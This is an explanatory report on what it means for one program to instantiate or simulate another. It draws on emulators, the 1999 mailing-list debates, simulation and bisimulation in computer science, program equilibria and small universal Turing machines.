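# When does one program instantiate another?

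## What does it mean to say that one program instantiates another?

In computer science and the philosophy of mind, one program instantiates another when running the first also amounts to running the second. Informally, the first program can perfectly simulate the second. For example, when a laptop plays an old console game through an emulator, it carries out the console's instructions by executing its own. People who work with computers use this idea without trouble, but a mathematical definition that classifies every case correctly is much harder to find, and no proposal has been generally accepted.

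The question matters most to computational functionalists, who think that having a mind, or being conscious, consists in running the right kind of computation. On that view, whether a machine houses a mind depends on which programs it is running, and the number of minds may depend on how many times it is running them. Functionalists may therefore need a precise account of instantiation, though engineers can do without one.

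### Programs, states and maps

Here, a program is a set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and an input. Some programs also have a rule for outputs. *Computational Implementation* (2016), a philosophical paper on how abstract models of computation relate to physical systems, emphasizes that specifying a computation means specifying a program whose instructions the computation must conform to. In the definition above, the rule for moving between states serves as those instructions.

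Take a counter with four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two inputs. The input "step" adds 1, except that it takes 3 back to 0. The input "hold" leaves the state unchanged. A run is the sequence of states that a program passes through from a given starting state on a given series of inputs. If the counter starts at 2 and receives step, hold, step, its run is 2, 3, 3, 0.

Another program has only a left switch and a right switch, each either off (0) or on (1). Its three inputs are "flip", which changes the right switch, "carry", which changes the left switch if the right one is off, and "wait", which does nothing. This program can do what the counter does if it receives a flip and then a carry for every step, and two waits for every hold. The table shows one step from each starting state.

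| Counter before | Switches before | After "flip" | After "carry" | Counter after "step" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 00 | 01 | 01 | 1 |
| 1 | 01 | 00 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 00 | 0 |

The counter is the target program, which someone claims is running inside another program, the host. Here the host is the switch program. Two rules connect them. The encoding turns the target's starting state and inputs into a starting state and inputs for the host. For example, state 1 becomes 01, and "step" becomes "flip, carry". The state map goes the other way and assigns a target state to each host state, so 10 stands for 2.

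The map gives the right run only together with an instruction to apply it after every second host input. On its way from 1 to 2, the host passes through 00, which stands for 0. An observer who applied the map after every input would therefore read 1, 0, 2, a sequence that no counter of this kind produces.

A real emulator has the same parts on a larger scale. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?*, a post on the qudent blog, describes a hypothetical person who wants to play the original Tetris, written for a Soviet computer called the Elektronika 60, but has only the binary, the raw machine instructions. This person writes an emulator, a host that reproduces another machine's states and instructions step by step, and runs it on a MacBook. The emulator keeps a record of what the Elektronika's memory would hold, looks up each Elektronika instruction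 in turn, and updates the record as that instruction requires. Its execution trace, which is the history of instructions and memory states along with the causal links that produced them, then "implicitly contains" all the original computer's calculations, in the post's phrase. The state map picks out the part of the MacBook's memory that holds the record, and the encoding turns a key press on a modern keyboard into the signal that the Soviet machine would have received.

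The example has two targets, the Elektronika and Tetris running on it. ACM Queue describes an emulator as presenting simulated hardware to the programs that run under it, so Tetris has the same instructions and memory to work with as it had in the 1980s. The emulator can also run every other program for the machine. Edmund Griffiths, who wrote an online emulator of the Manchester Baby, an early computer, contrasts this with converting a single program to run on new machines, which is why people can still play Tetris without an Elektronika 60.

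Whether a converted Tetris instantiates the original is much less clear. A programmer could write one from scratch that shows the same falling pieces but has nothing inside that corresponds to the original's memory. So matching outputs doesn't seem to be enough for perfect simulation. *Help: When are two computations isomorphic?*, a forum discussion, makes the same point with two ways of testing whether a number is prime, one by brute force and one by a quick, clever method. The answers always agree, but one contributor would probably not treat the two as equivalent for most purposes, and another takes the words "the same computation" to imply that the steps matter. One of the main differences between definitions is how many of the steps a host has to match, and how closely.

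### Programs and physical systems

In the Tetris case, the emulator is a program, and so is the Elektronika, taken as a set of states and a rule, so instantiation holds between two abstract things. Implementation is a different relation, which holds between a physical system, such as the MacBook on the desk, and a program that it runs.

Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, divides the philosophical literature along roughly this line. Some work concerns relations between abstract levels, as when a compiler translates a C program into assembly language and then machine code. Other work concerns the bottom of the hierarchy, where machine code has to correspond to concrete states of a device. He says little research has connected the two.

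Wiggershaus finds that virtually all accounts of physical computation share the idea that a sequence of formal states maps to the evolution of a physical system. The two-switch host needed the same kind of map. If we treat a host program's states as physical states and its rule as a law of nature, a definition of implementation becomes a definition of instantiation. The objections to such definitions also carry over, including the triviality arguments, according to which almost every system runs almost every program if the map is chosen cleverly enough.

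Physical systems still differ from programs in that they don't come with a list of their states. Somebody has to decide which features of the MacBook count as its states and where one state ends and the next begins. Wiggershaus quotes the philosophers Bueno and Colyvan, who write that "the world does not come equipped with a set of objects" and relations on them, since our theories supply these. Asking only about programs avoids this difficulty, so if no definition works even for programs, one is unlikely to work for physical systems.

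Writers disagree on the vocabulary. In *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, Rapaport (2005) applies "implement" to abstract things as well as physical ones. For example, a programmer can implement a stack (a store from which the last item in is the first out) as a list, which is itself an abstract data type. Rapaport also counts simulation as a kind of implementation. Other writers contrast "simulate" with "instantiate", as in the claim that an AI system can simulate consciousness but cannot instantiate it. For them, a simulation is only a likeness. In this report, a host that perfectly simulates a target program also instantiates it, so the target itself runs, and "implement" applies only to physical systems. No choice of words can settle whether a perfectly simulated mind is a mind.

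### The missing definition

Members of internet mailing lists were arguing about the problem by early 1999. Wei Dai's *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), posted to one such list on 14 January, poses a puzzle about counting. Suppose two computers independently run the same AI program on the same inputs. If computation gives rise to consciousness, they should produce twice as much conscious experience as one computer would. Now replace the second computer with one that merely copies the first computer's state after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, there is now only one instance of it. If it depends on information, there are two copies of the state at any time, so the amount of conscious experience doubles.

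The next day Dai explained why he leaned towards information. If consciousness rests on computation, he argued, some computations must be instantiated "more often" than others, but "so far we don't have a formal definition of 'instantiation of a computation'". Three days later, Jacques Mallah (1999) quoted this remark in *The implementation problem* and replied that turning to information didn't help, because the whole problem was that nobody had defined when a physical system contains the proper information either.

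He then offered two criteria. A mapping from the system to the formal states must have the correct causal relationships, and it must preserve the information structure of those states, for example the way their parts are indexed. Mallah thought the causal criterion trivial for any initial value problem, meaning a system whose later states follow from its starting state by a fixed law. So the structural criterion must do most to distinguish systems that instantiate a program from those that don't. For the two-switch program, it would presumably require the physical system to have two separate parts, one for each switch, rather than a single lump that somebody had labelled "10".

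Mallah's objection to Dai seems right. The second computer in the puzzle holds a copy of the first computer's state only under some map from the second computer's memory to that state. The problem of choosing a map therefore remains when we talk about information instead of computation.

In March, in another discussion, Hal (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, listed three statements that all look true but cannot all be true: whether a given system is running a given program is a matter of interpretation; running the proper program can create any conscious entity; and whether a given conscious entity exists is an objective matter. Hal leaned towards denying the first. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who had given up the second after trying and failing to define when one process instantiates another without reference to an observer.

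By June, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, had concluded that nobody could define instantiation objectively. The only definition he had reached was a "cognitive" one that relied on notions such as salience and relevance to a particular problem, and he saw no way to formalize it. He argued that talk of causes always reflects somebody's interests. When a startled person drops a cup, one observer blames the fright, another blames the loosened grip, and someone who grew up without gravity blames gravity. This is a reason to expect trouble for any definition that relies on causal connections, but it is far from a proof. In March, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Computability of consciousness*, had promised to reconsider if someone showed him an objective definition that survived his objections. Dai (1999), in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, suggested that a computational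 theory of consciousness might not need a definition of instantiation.

People had already written definitions down when Dai remarked that one was missing. Baker's 1977 technical report, *Simulation in a Theory of Programmable Machines*, formally defined simulation between machines controlled by programs. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed an account of when a physical process realizes an abstract structure, and Nick Bostrom (1999) summarized it in *Re: Computability of consciousness*, in the discussion that Hal and Yudkowsky were having. But there was no definition that people accepted as capturing the informal notion, and there still isn't. The qudent post gives the usual reason, which is that its writer knows of no formalization for ordinary computers that avoids both false positives and false negatives.

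*When Does One Program Embed Another?* (2016), a blog post on the same puzzle, also finds it fairly clear intuitively when one program is running inside another, but tricky to formalize. Its easy case is a program that calls another as a subroutine, because many programming formalisms mark such calls in the program's text. The Tetris emulator is not easy in this sense, because its text need not contain a call to Tetris, which it receives as data.

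### Tests for a definition

To judge a proposal, we need some cases where the verdict is already clear and some requirements for the form of the answer, and five in total are enough.

1. A running copy passes. If a second machine runs the four-state counter from the same start on the same inputs, it instantiates the counter.
2. A step-by-step emulator passes. The Elektronika inside the MacBook counts, however differently the two machines arrange their memory.
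3. An idle object fails. A stone does not run the counter, and neither does a program with a single state that it never leaves.
4. The verdict does not depend on an observer's labels. Two people who attach different names to the host's states should reach the same answer.
5. The definition fixes how many instances there are. Two separate machines that each run the counter make two.

Much of the difficulty is in finding a definition that includes the emulator but excludes idle objects such as the stone. The definition has to allow elaborate maps, since the MacBook's memory looks nothing like the Elektronika's, but it also has to rule out some elaborate maps for a principled reason. A definition that allows too many maps will count a great many things as instantiations. Hal (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, noted that a trivial program that counts upwards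 forever eventually creates every possible pattern, and so by some definitions would produce a process that imitates a human mind.

These tests rest on intuition, and a theorist can reject them. Hal described a position, close to that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, that all possible conscious entities are equally real and that, from some point of view, a sofa contains Einstein's consciousness as much as his brain did. Anyone who accepts this position would reject the idle-object test. The counting test can also be disputed. *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), a message in Dai's thread, records the opinion that it matters only whether the program is instantiated, not how fast, how many times or in what medium.

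The tests leave out recordings and lookup tables because people disagree about whether these instantiate the program. Suppose a device stores the run 2, 3, 3, 0 and plays it back. It passes through the counter's states in the right order. But if the second input had been "step" instead of "hold", the counter would have gone 2, 3, 0, 1, while the recording would still have shown 2, 3, 3, 0. The copying computer in Dai's puzzle is a recording of this kind, made while the original runs.

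A lookup table stores an answer for every possible input history instead of computing it. For the counter, started at 0 and limited to ten inputs, the table has 2,046 entries, each containing the counter's final state. Unlike the recording, the table has the right answer even for inputs that nobody gave, but no part of it ever adds 1.

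## Why do running copies count, and what makes something a copy?

Suppose two machines run the four-state counter from the same starting state on the same inputs. To treat the second machine as a host for the counter, we need only the simplest state map, which sends 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and so on. The encoding leaves every input unchanged, and the map applies after every input. The match would also hold for any other inputs, because both machines follow the same rule. Anyone who denies that the second machine runs the counter has to find something it lacks other than the states and the rule, which are the same in both machines.

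Copies of a program can run on different hardware. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) distinguishes duplication, which reproduces a system's physical makeup and organization, from realization, which needs only the organization. A counter made of brass gears does not duplicate one made of transistors, but both can run the same program.

*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes two machines that are harder to classify. The first copies each new state from another computer, as in Dai's puzzle, and then computes the same state from a saved record of the previous one. The second computes the state first and then overwrites it with the copy. Both do the same work and hold the same state at the end of every step, but they would respond differently to a changed input. If somebody gave a new input to either machine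 but not to the computer it copies from, the first would finish in the right state, whereas the second would erase its own response. So only the first matches the counter on every input. It would be strange if the order of two operations decided whether a program was running, which is some reason to doubt that the requirement is right as it stands.

### Both directions, and chains

Copies can host each other, because the map between them works equally well in both directions. An emulated machine generally can't host its emulator. The MacBook runs the Elektronika, for example, but the Elektronika has far too little memory to run a MacBook.

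In a smaller example, we can prove that the switch program can host the counter but the counter can't host the switch program. Any series of steps and holds moves the counter forward by a fixed amount, so it changes either all four states or none. The switch program's "carry" changes 00 and 10 but leaves 01 and 11 alone. No series of counter inputs does this, whatever labels we give the counter's states. The proof assumes that the encoding translates "carry" the same way every time. An encoding that first checked the switches' positions could choose a suitable number of steps, but then the encoding would be doing the switch program's computation.

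Instantiation should also chain. Suppose a future machine emulates the MacBook while the MacBook emulates the Elektronika. One state map takes the future machine's state to the MacBook's, and another takes the MacBook's state to the Elektronika's. Applying the first and then the second gives the Elektronika's state from the future machine's. If each MacBook instruction takes 20 instructions on the future machine, and each Elektronika instruction takes 50 on the MacBook, then one Elektronika instruction takes 1,000 on the future machine, and Tetris still runs, though slowly.

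Formal relations in the tradition of the computer scientist Robin Milner's simulation relation have these properties. For example, *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (2013) uses a one-way relation that holds between every state and itself. If it holds from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, it also holds from the first to the third. The two-way version is an equivalence relation, so it also holds in both directions.

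### Programs that never run

A file on a disk can contain the counter's whole rule, but the file doesn't change while nobody opens it, so it fails to instantiate the counter for the same reason as the stone. However, once we fix a starting state and a series of inputs, the counter's run exists as a mathematical sequence whether or not any machine goes through it, so it isn't obvious what a machine adds.

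People argued about this in an online debate over "l-zombies", programs that would compute some human being's thoughts if anybody ran them, but that nobody ever runs. Some participants held that such a program never thinks or says anything, just as a calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9. On their view, consciousness belongs to the process of running. One of them argued that the other side was mixing two hypothetical worlds, because the program announces that it is conscious only in a world where somebody runs it, and in that world it isn't an l-zombie.

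An opponent replied that pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it, and that a program likewise has an output even if nobody runs it. The opponent thought that consciousness also belongs to the program itself, so the idea of an l-zombie makes no sense.

The comparison with pi shows that there are facts about what a program would do even if it never runs, but not that the program is running. If existing in mathematics were enough for a program to be running, Tetris would be running even if nobody had ever built a computer. Someone can accept that conclusion, but they would lose the distinction between programs that are running and programs that aren't, which a definition of instantiation is supposed to draw.

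The other side has a gap too, since the person who introduced l-zombies admitted to having no rule for deciding whether a given physical process instantiates a given program. They called this a weak point of the view and a reason to take more seriously the idea that all mathematical structures exist equally, which would not need such a rule.

A running copy therefore requires a physical system that implements the host, either directly or through a chain of emulators.

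### How much can a copy change?

Suppose the second machine runs at a tenth of the speed. It goes through the same states in the same order, but takes longer. A program as defined here doesn't specify how long each step takes, so the slow machine still runs a copy. Timing matters indirectly if inputs come from outside. A Tetris player who presses a key after ten seconds will catch the falling piece higher up on the slow machine. The run is then different, but the program still follows the same rule.

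A paused run can also match, if the state map skips the pause. A hibernating laptop writes its memory to disk and switches off, and its programs are only files until it wakes. The next state then follows from the last one by the usual rule. If nobody switches the laptop on again, the run ends where it stopped.

Renaming a program's variables changes its text, and also its states if we count names as part of them. A one-to-one map recovers the original states, and the pattern of moves between them stays the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) point out in *When are two algorithms the same?* that renaming can still matter in practice, because a real compiler will crash if every name is as long as *War and Peace*.

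Recompiling a program can remove some of the states it passes through. Suppose the source code steps the counter four times in a row. Since four steps return the counter to where it began, an optimizing compiler may leave them out. The counter still starts and ends in the right state, but the three states in between never occur. This is harmless for a counter, but if the steps were moments in a simulated person's life, a functionalist would want to know whether the compiler had removed those moments.

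How much of a program survives a rewrite in another language depends on the programmer. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes that two programs express the same algorithm if their execution traces match, even when their texts differ. Its example is two differently written programs that each return whatever truth value they receive. This standard seems sensible, but it depends heavily on what a trace includes. If a trace lists every machine instruction, almost any recompilation produces a different algorithm, whereas every correct method of doing a task is the same algorithm if a trace lists only inputs and outputs.

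Angius and Primiero (2018), in *The logic of identity and copy for computational artefacts*, distinguish exact, inexact and approximate copies. In *Copying safety and liveness properties of computational artefacts*, they argue that only exact copies are sure to preserve safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). They give algorithms for checking whether inexact and approximate copies preserve them. What makes one program a copy of another also matters in law, because it bears on who has infringed a software owner's rights. Yet *Infringing Software Property Rights* calls this question "a largely neglected problem" in computer ethics.

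### Same text

Requiring identical source text would avoid these judgements, but it can work badly, as an example from game theory shows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a program game, the players submit programs to choose for them, and each program receives the other's source text as input.

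*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate. This is an equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against any other program, so neither player can gain by switching. In 2004, Tennenholtz used programs that compare texts to prove, much more generally, that players can achieve any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least as much as they could secure if the others did their worst.

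These equilibria are very fragile. If someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other even though they implement the same policy. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, similarly objects to identifying algorithms by their text, since adding a comment or a blank space would produce a new algorithm.

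Cooper and colleagues prefer programs that run their opponents. Oesterheld's earlier program of this kind cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and cooperates only if the opponent does in that run. When two of these programs meet, each run may start another inside it, but eventually one of them cooperates outright, and then all the programs waiting on it cooperate too. With ε at one in ten, the chain contains ten programs on average. The exact source text no longer matters, since "two programs that act the same are treated the same". However, Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared source of random numbers, programs of this kind can't achieve everything in Tennenholtz's result.

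### Same answers

In a game, only the chosen move affects the payoffs, so programs that always make the same move can be treated as the same. But producing the same output is much too loose a criterion for instantiation, as the two ways of testing for primes suggested.

Insertion sort and merge sort can both sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and moves it to its place among the numbers before it. Merge sort puts short stretches in order and then combines them.

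| Stage | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 2 3 1 | 4 2 3 1 |
| First change | 2 4 3 1 | 2 4 3 1 |
| Second change | 2 3 4 1 | 2 4 1 3 |
| End | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Insertion sort and merge sort produce the same result for every list, but they go through different states and do different amounts of work. Given 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than about 9,000. If producing the same outputs were enough to instantiate a program, a machine running insertion sort would also be running merge sort, even though it never merges lists.

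### Is there a standard in between?

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that would capture when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues argue that no such relation exists, and they support this with good examples, though not a proof.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a modern version and an original one. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Given 6 and 21, it replaces 21 with the remainder 3, finds that 3 divides 6, and outputs 3. Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, going from (6, 21) to (6, 15), (6, 9), (6, 3) and (3, 3). It is slower, and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. Despite these differences, most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. Competent people can therefore disagree about whether two algorithms are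 the same.

One person may also give different answers for different purposes. Suppose a program has to feed the output of Q into P. It can store Q's whole output, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. Or it can run Q again every time P needs another character, which saves memory but takes much longer. The same person may regard this choice as an implementation detail when they have plenty of time and memory, but not when they are short of either.

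The third difficulty is that small differences add up. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the results. This is merge sort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to make a new algorithm, yet a series of such changes turns one method into the other. If each program in the series is the same algorithm as the next, and sameness is transitive, then merge sort and insertion sort are the same algorithm.

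Doubrovinski responds to this sort of trouble by measuring a distance between programs instead of asking for a yes or no. The measure uses transformations, computable rules that turn any program into one with the same input-output behaviour. If K(s) is the length of the shortest description of a transformation s, the distance between programs i and j is

d(i, j) = the minimum, over all chains s₁, …, sₙ leading from i to j, of the largest K(sₘ) in the chain.

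Renaming variables takes only a short rule, so the renamed program is very close to the original. But the distance across a long chain of programs is no greater than its most complex step requires. For a class of fixed size, a short rule can enlarge the stacks in Blass's program by one and leave all other programs unchanged, so a chain of such steps puts merge sort and insertion sort close together. That seems wrong if the distance is meant to track differences between methods. Doubrovinski also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate these distances even roughly, and leaves open whether this is the only reasonable measure. The measure compares only programs that compute the same function, so it can't relate an emulator to the machine inside it.

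I think the argument against Shore's relation does much less damage to instantiation. 

Shore wanted a relation that holds in both directions, but instantiation usually holds in only one. Blass and colleagues mention that a reader who comes to understand a detailed program B may say it is "just the same as" the abstract program A, but is unlikely to say that A is just the same as B. They dismiss this as a loose way of talking about implementation, but this one-way relation is close to the one between a host and its target.

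A one-way relation can also give a clear answer where it is debatable whether two programs are the same. In the example with 6 and 21, the subtraction version passes through the pair 6 and 3, which the division version holds after its first step. An observer who reads the numbers each time the larger has fallen below the smaller will see the division version's run. Nothing in the division version corresponds to (6, 15), unless the state map does the subtracting. So the subtraction version plausibly instantiates the division version, but not the reverse.

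The exam papers are also less of a problem. If every link in a chain is a perfect simulation, the whole chain is one, because exact maps combine into an exact map. Changing the size of the stacks alters the intermediate states, so the first link can fail a strict standard. A definition that allowed only fairly simple maps would bring the problem back, since combining many simple maps can produce a complicated one.

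Although purposes vary, a definition can still be precise for one of them. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007), for example, requires equivalent algorithms to have the same states and starting states, and to behave alike in all possible situations. This definition is too strict for instantiation, because the MacBook's states differ from the Elektronika's.

The problem of choosing a level of detail does carry over. Blass and colleagues note that if we write both versions of Euclid's method for a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, the difference between them can disappear. Whether a host matches every step of a target therefore depends on what we count as a step. The Elektronika's designers settled this for their machine when they specified its instructions. Nobody has done the same for a brain, and a functionalist who thinks that the existence of a mind is an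 objective matter can't let the answer depend on the asker's purpose.

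## What definitions does computer science already have?

Computer scientists have used a precise, one-way definition of simulation since about 1970. It requires a map from the host's states to the target's. The host simulates the target if, for every host state and input, letting the host take its step and then applying the map gives the same target state as applying the map first and then letting the target take its step.

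In symbols, let H(q, x) be the state that the host reaches from state q on input x, let T(s, x) be the state that the target reaches from s on x, and let h be the map. The condition is

h(H(q, x)) = T(h(q), x), for every host state q and every input x.

Mathematicians call a map of this kind a homomorphism. The condition is about a single step, but it covers runs of any length, because if the map gives the right target state now, it will also give the right one after every later input. We can therefore check a host with eight states and two inputs by looking at only 16 cases, even though the number of possible runs is infinite.

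A second copy of the four-state counter meets the condition, since each of its states can stand for the same state in the original. The stone fails the condition if it has only one state, because if that state stands for 2, it still stands for 2 after a "step", when the counter has moved to 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's triviality argument drops the assumption that the stone has only one state.

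### The program that never got written

Robin Milner wanted a definition because programmers often store data in an unnatural form. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) transcribes part of a handwritten memo from 1970 in which he explained the problem. A clause in a theorem-prover is naturally a set of formulae, but a programmer may store it as a string because the most common operations then run faster. The programmer still thinks about sets, so must have a mapping between strings and sets in mind. Milner proposed to make this mapping explicit and to show how the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written".

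One of Milner's examples replaces every occurrence of a character in one array with the contents of another array. Given "foo", "bar" and the character "o", it should produce "fbarbar". The ideal program uses list operations, such as taking the first element, while the real program does not. Milner hoped for a homomorphism from the real program's states to the ideal program's, because each variable in the ideal program is a function of variables in the real one. If the ideal program always finishes with the right answer, and the real program simulates it, then the real program always finishes with the right answer too.

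Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, counted two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other, even if they represent data or control the order of operations differently. He called the resulting classes of programs "approximations" to algorithms, which is a weaker claim than Shore later asked for.

*Where simulation came from* quotes Davide Sangiorgi, a former student of Milner's, who thinks the most important contribution may have been the proof method. The prover lists the pairs of related states and checks each pair separately, instead of reasoning about whole runs. Large verification projects, such as the one for the operating-system kernel seL4, use the same idea.

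In an exercise in his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth asks readers to define when one computational method (the host) simulates another (the target). The exercise, reproduced on the web page *TAOCP 1.1 Exercise 9*, describes a method by its states, starting states, final states and rule for the next state. The host should mimic every computation of the target, but it may take more steps and keep more information in its states. For example, the target might be Euclid's algorithm, and the host a computer whose states include everything in its memory and registers.

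The web page's solution, which is not Knuth's own, requires the host to keep representing the old target state until it reaches the new one. The two-switch program would fail this requirement because it passes through 00, which represents 0, on its way from 1 to 2. The solution also requires every host state to represent some target state, but most possible contents of a MacBook's memory don't represent any state of an Elektronika. A definition that admits emulators has to relax both requirements.

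### One run, two counters

A host counter with eight states, 0 to 7, can simulate the four-state counter. Its "step" adds 1, except that it takes 7 back to 0, and its "hold" changes nothing. The map sends each host state to its remainder after division by 4. Each step adds 1 to the remainder or returns it from 3 to 0, just as in the four-state counter. This includes the host's step from 7 to 0, since 7 has remainder 3. A hold leaves the remainder unchanged. The map ignores whether the host is in the lower or the upper half of its range.

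A different map halves the host's state and rounds down. With this map, the encoding gives the host each input twice, and an observer applies the map after every second input. Two steps add 2 to the host's state, which adds 1 to the mapped state. From 6 or 7, two steps lead to 0 or 1, so the mapped state goes from 3 to 0. Two holds change nothing. The host therefore also simulates the four-state counter at half speed.

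| Steps given to the host | Host state | Remainder after division by 4 | Half, rounded down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (not read) |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | (not read) |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | (not read) |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | (not read) |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This single run contains two runs of the four-state counter, one that goes round twice and one that goes round once. If we write the host's state as three binary digits, the remainder is the last two digits and the half is the first two, so the counters share the middle digit rather than occupying separate parts of the host.

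Many other maps work. For example, we could add 1 to every remainder, with 3 becoming 0, and still meet the condition, because the four-state counter's states all behave alike. There are four maps at full speed and sixteen at half speed, but it would be odd to conclude that one small counter contains twenty others. We could reasonably treat maps that differ only in their starting point as one instance, but it would still be unclear whether the half-speed counter is a second instance. The definition covers only whether a suitable map exists, so it doesn't pass the counting test.

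### Looser matching

The half-speed map already relaxes the definition, since it lets the host take several steps for each step of the target. The relaxed definition ignores speed and what happens between readings. Emulators need this freedom. The loosest version, which is roughly the physicist David Wolpert's definition, checks only the final state.

Other definitions replace the map with a relation, a list of pairs of host and target states in which any state can appear more than once. Floyd's unpublished draft *Examples of Machine Simulations* (1988) uses such relations to show how machines with few operations can simulate machines with more. For example, the target might be able to read the next input symbol without removing it, while the host has to remove a symbol to read it and then keeps it in a small store called a buffer. If the target's remaining input is "abc", the host can represent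 it either with all three symbols still waiting or with "a" in the buffer and "bc" waiting. The relation pairs both of these host states with the same target state.

Pairing one host state with several target states is riskier. Suppose the four-state counter is the host and the eight-state counter is the target, and we pair 0 with 0 and 4, 1 with 1 and 5, and so on. Any input takes each pair to another pair on the list, so the host seems to simulate the target, even though the host's state doesn't determine which half of the range the target is in. A state map couldn't do this, because four host states can't stand for eight target states. We could pair the stone's single state with every state of the counter in the same way. A relational definition can exclude the stone only if it also requires paired states to agree on something, such as their outputs.

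Lynch and Vaandrager bring many of these techniques together. Their refinements are functions, like the state map, while their forward and backward simulations are relations. A forward simulation starts from a pair of states and matches the host's next step. A backward simulation starts from the states after a step and works back to a matching pair before it. This helps when the target makes a choice earlier than the host.

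Under bisimulation, two programs are equivalent if each can match every visible action of the other and the states they reach also match in this way. This definition suits programs that keep interacting with their surroundings and may have several possible next steps. In *Algebraic laws for nondeterminism and concurrency*, Hennessy and Milner argued that an input-output function isn't a natural way to express what such programs mean, and proposed that programs are equivalent if no observer can tell them apart.

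Three drinks machines illustrate the options. Machine A takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Machine B selects one of the two at random as it takes the coin, then offers only that drink. Machine C usually works like A but sometimes jams after taking the coin.

- Trace equivalence compares only the possible sequences of actions, and ignores when a machine makes its choices. It treats A and B as the same, because both can take a coin and serve tea, or take a coin and serve coffee.
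- Simulation separates A from B. After the coin, A can match whatever B does, but a B that has settled on tea can't match an A that serves coffee. However, A and C simulate each other, because a jammed machine takes no action that A would have to match. Simulation ignores what a machine might refuse to do.
- Bisimulation separates A from C as well, because C can reach a state in which it refuses both drinks and A can't.

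Rob van Glabbeek, a computer scientist, has catalogued many equivalences that are stricter than trace equivalence but looser than bisimulation, and he explains them by the tests an observer would need to perform. To detect every difference that counts under bisimulation, an observer may have to return to the same state repeatedly and try every way the machine could continue. Some computer scientists consider this unrealistic.

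The catalogue is of limited help with instantiation. If the current state and input always determine the next state, as they do for the counter, all these equivalences coincide, because the history of visible actions already contains everything an observer could find out. The equivalences then ignore the inner states. A counter with no visible actions is bisimilar to the stone. A counter that rings a bell whenever it returns to 0 is bisimilar to any program that rings on every fourth step, whatever that program does internally. A functionalist who thinks the steps of a computation matter therefore needs something closer to the state map.

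### Universal machines and encodings

People also use simulation to compare the computing power of different kinds of machine. They often prove that some machine of kind Y can simulate any machine of kind X. On Baker's account, such a claim requires a function from target states to host states, the opposite direction from the state map. If the target can go from a to b in one step, the host must be able to go from the state that represents a to the state that represents b, in any number of steps. If the target never halts when started from a, the host must never halt when started from the state that represents a.

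Taken literally, these conditions would let a stone simulate the four-state counter, which never halts, because one idle state could represent all four of the counter's states. The conditions need a further clause, such as a requirement that different target states have different representations. Baker was mainly interested in which functions a machine can compute, and for that purpose the outputs must also match.

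A universal machine can simulate every machine of some kind, usually every Turing machine. A Turing machine has finitely many states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. To make a universal machine simulate a particular Turing machine, someone writes an encoded description of that machine and its input on the universal machine's tape. *A weakly universal cellular automaton in the pentagrid with five states* (2014) calls encoding "an essential feature" of universality and notes that changing the encoding can make the universal machine faster or slower.

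The encoding attracted more attention as universal machines became smaller. The computer scientist John McCarthy hoped in the 1950s that the smallest one would reveal something about the nature of computation, but he recalled in *Simplest universal Turing machine* (2007) that both the proofs and the encodings became more elaborate instead. Neary and Woods report in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) that the best known simulations by some of the smallest machines were exponentially slow until newer work found efficient ones.

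Some small machines also start with symbols on the part of the tape that is normally blank. In Woods and Neary's *Small Semi-Weakly Universal Turing Machines* (2009), a weakly universal machine may have one word repeated forever to the left of its input and another to the right. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out that this pattern may be a fixed part of the universal machine's definition or may depend on the target. If it depends on the target, the dependence can be removed by having the machine always simulate one fixed universal machine, which in turn simulates the target.

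### The dispute over Wolfram's machine

In May 2007 Stephen Wolfram offered $25,000 to anyone who could determine whether a particular Turing machine with two states and three symbols was universal. If it was, it would be the smallest possible universal Turing machine, because no machine with two states and two symbols is universal. Alex Smith, an undergraduate, submitted a proof that it was. Wolfram (2007), in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved*, says that the first version of the proof in effect needed a separate universal computer to set up each program. Smith revised it, and in October Wolfram announced that Smith had won.

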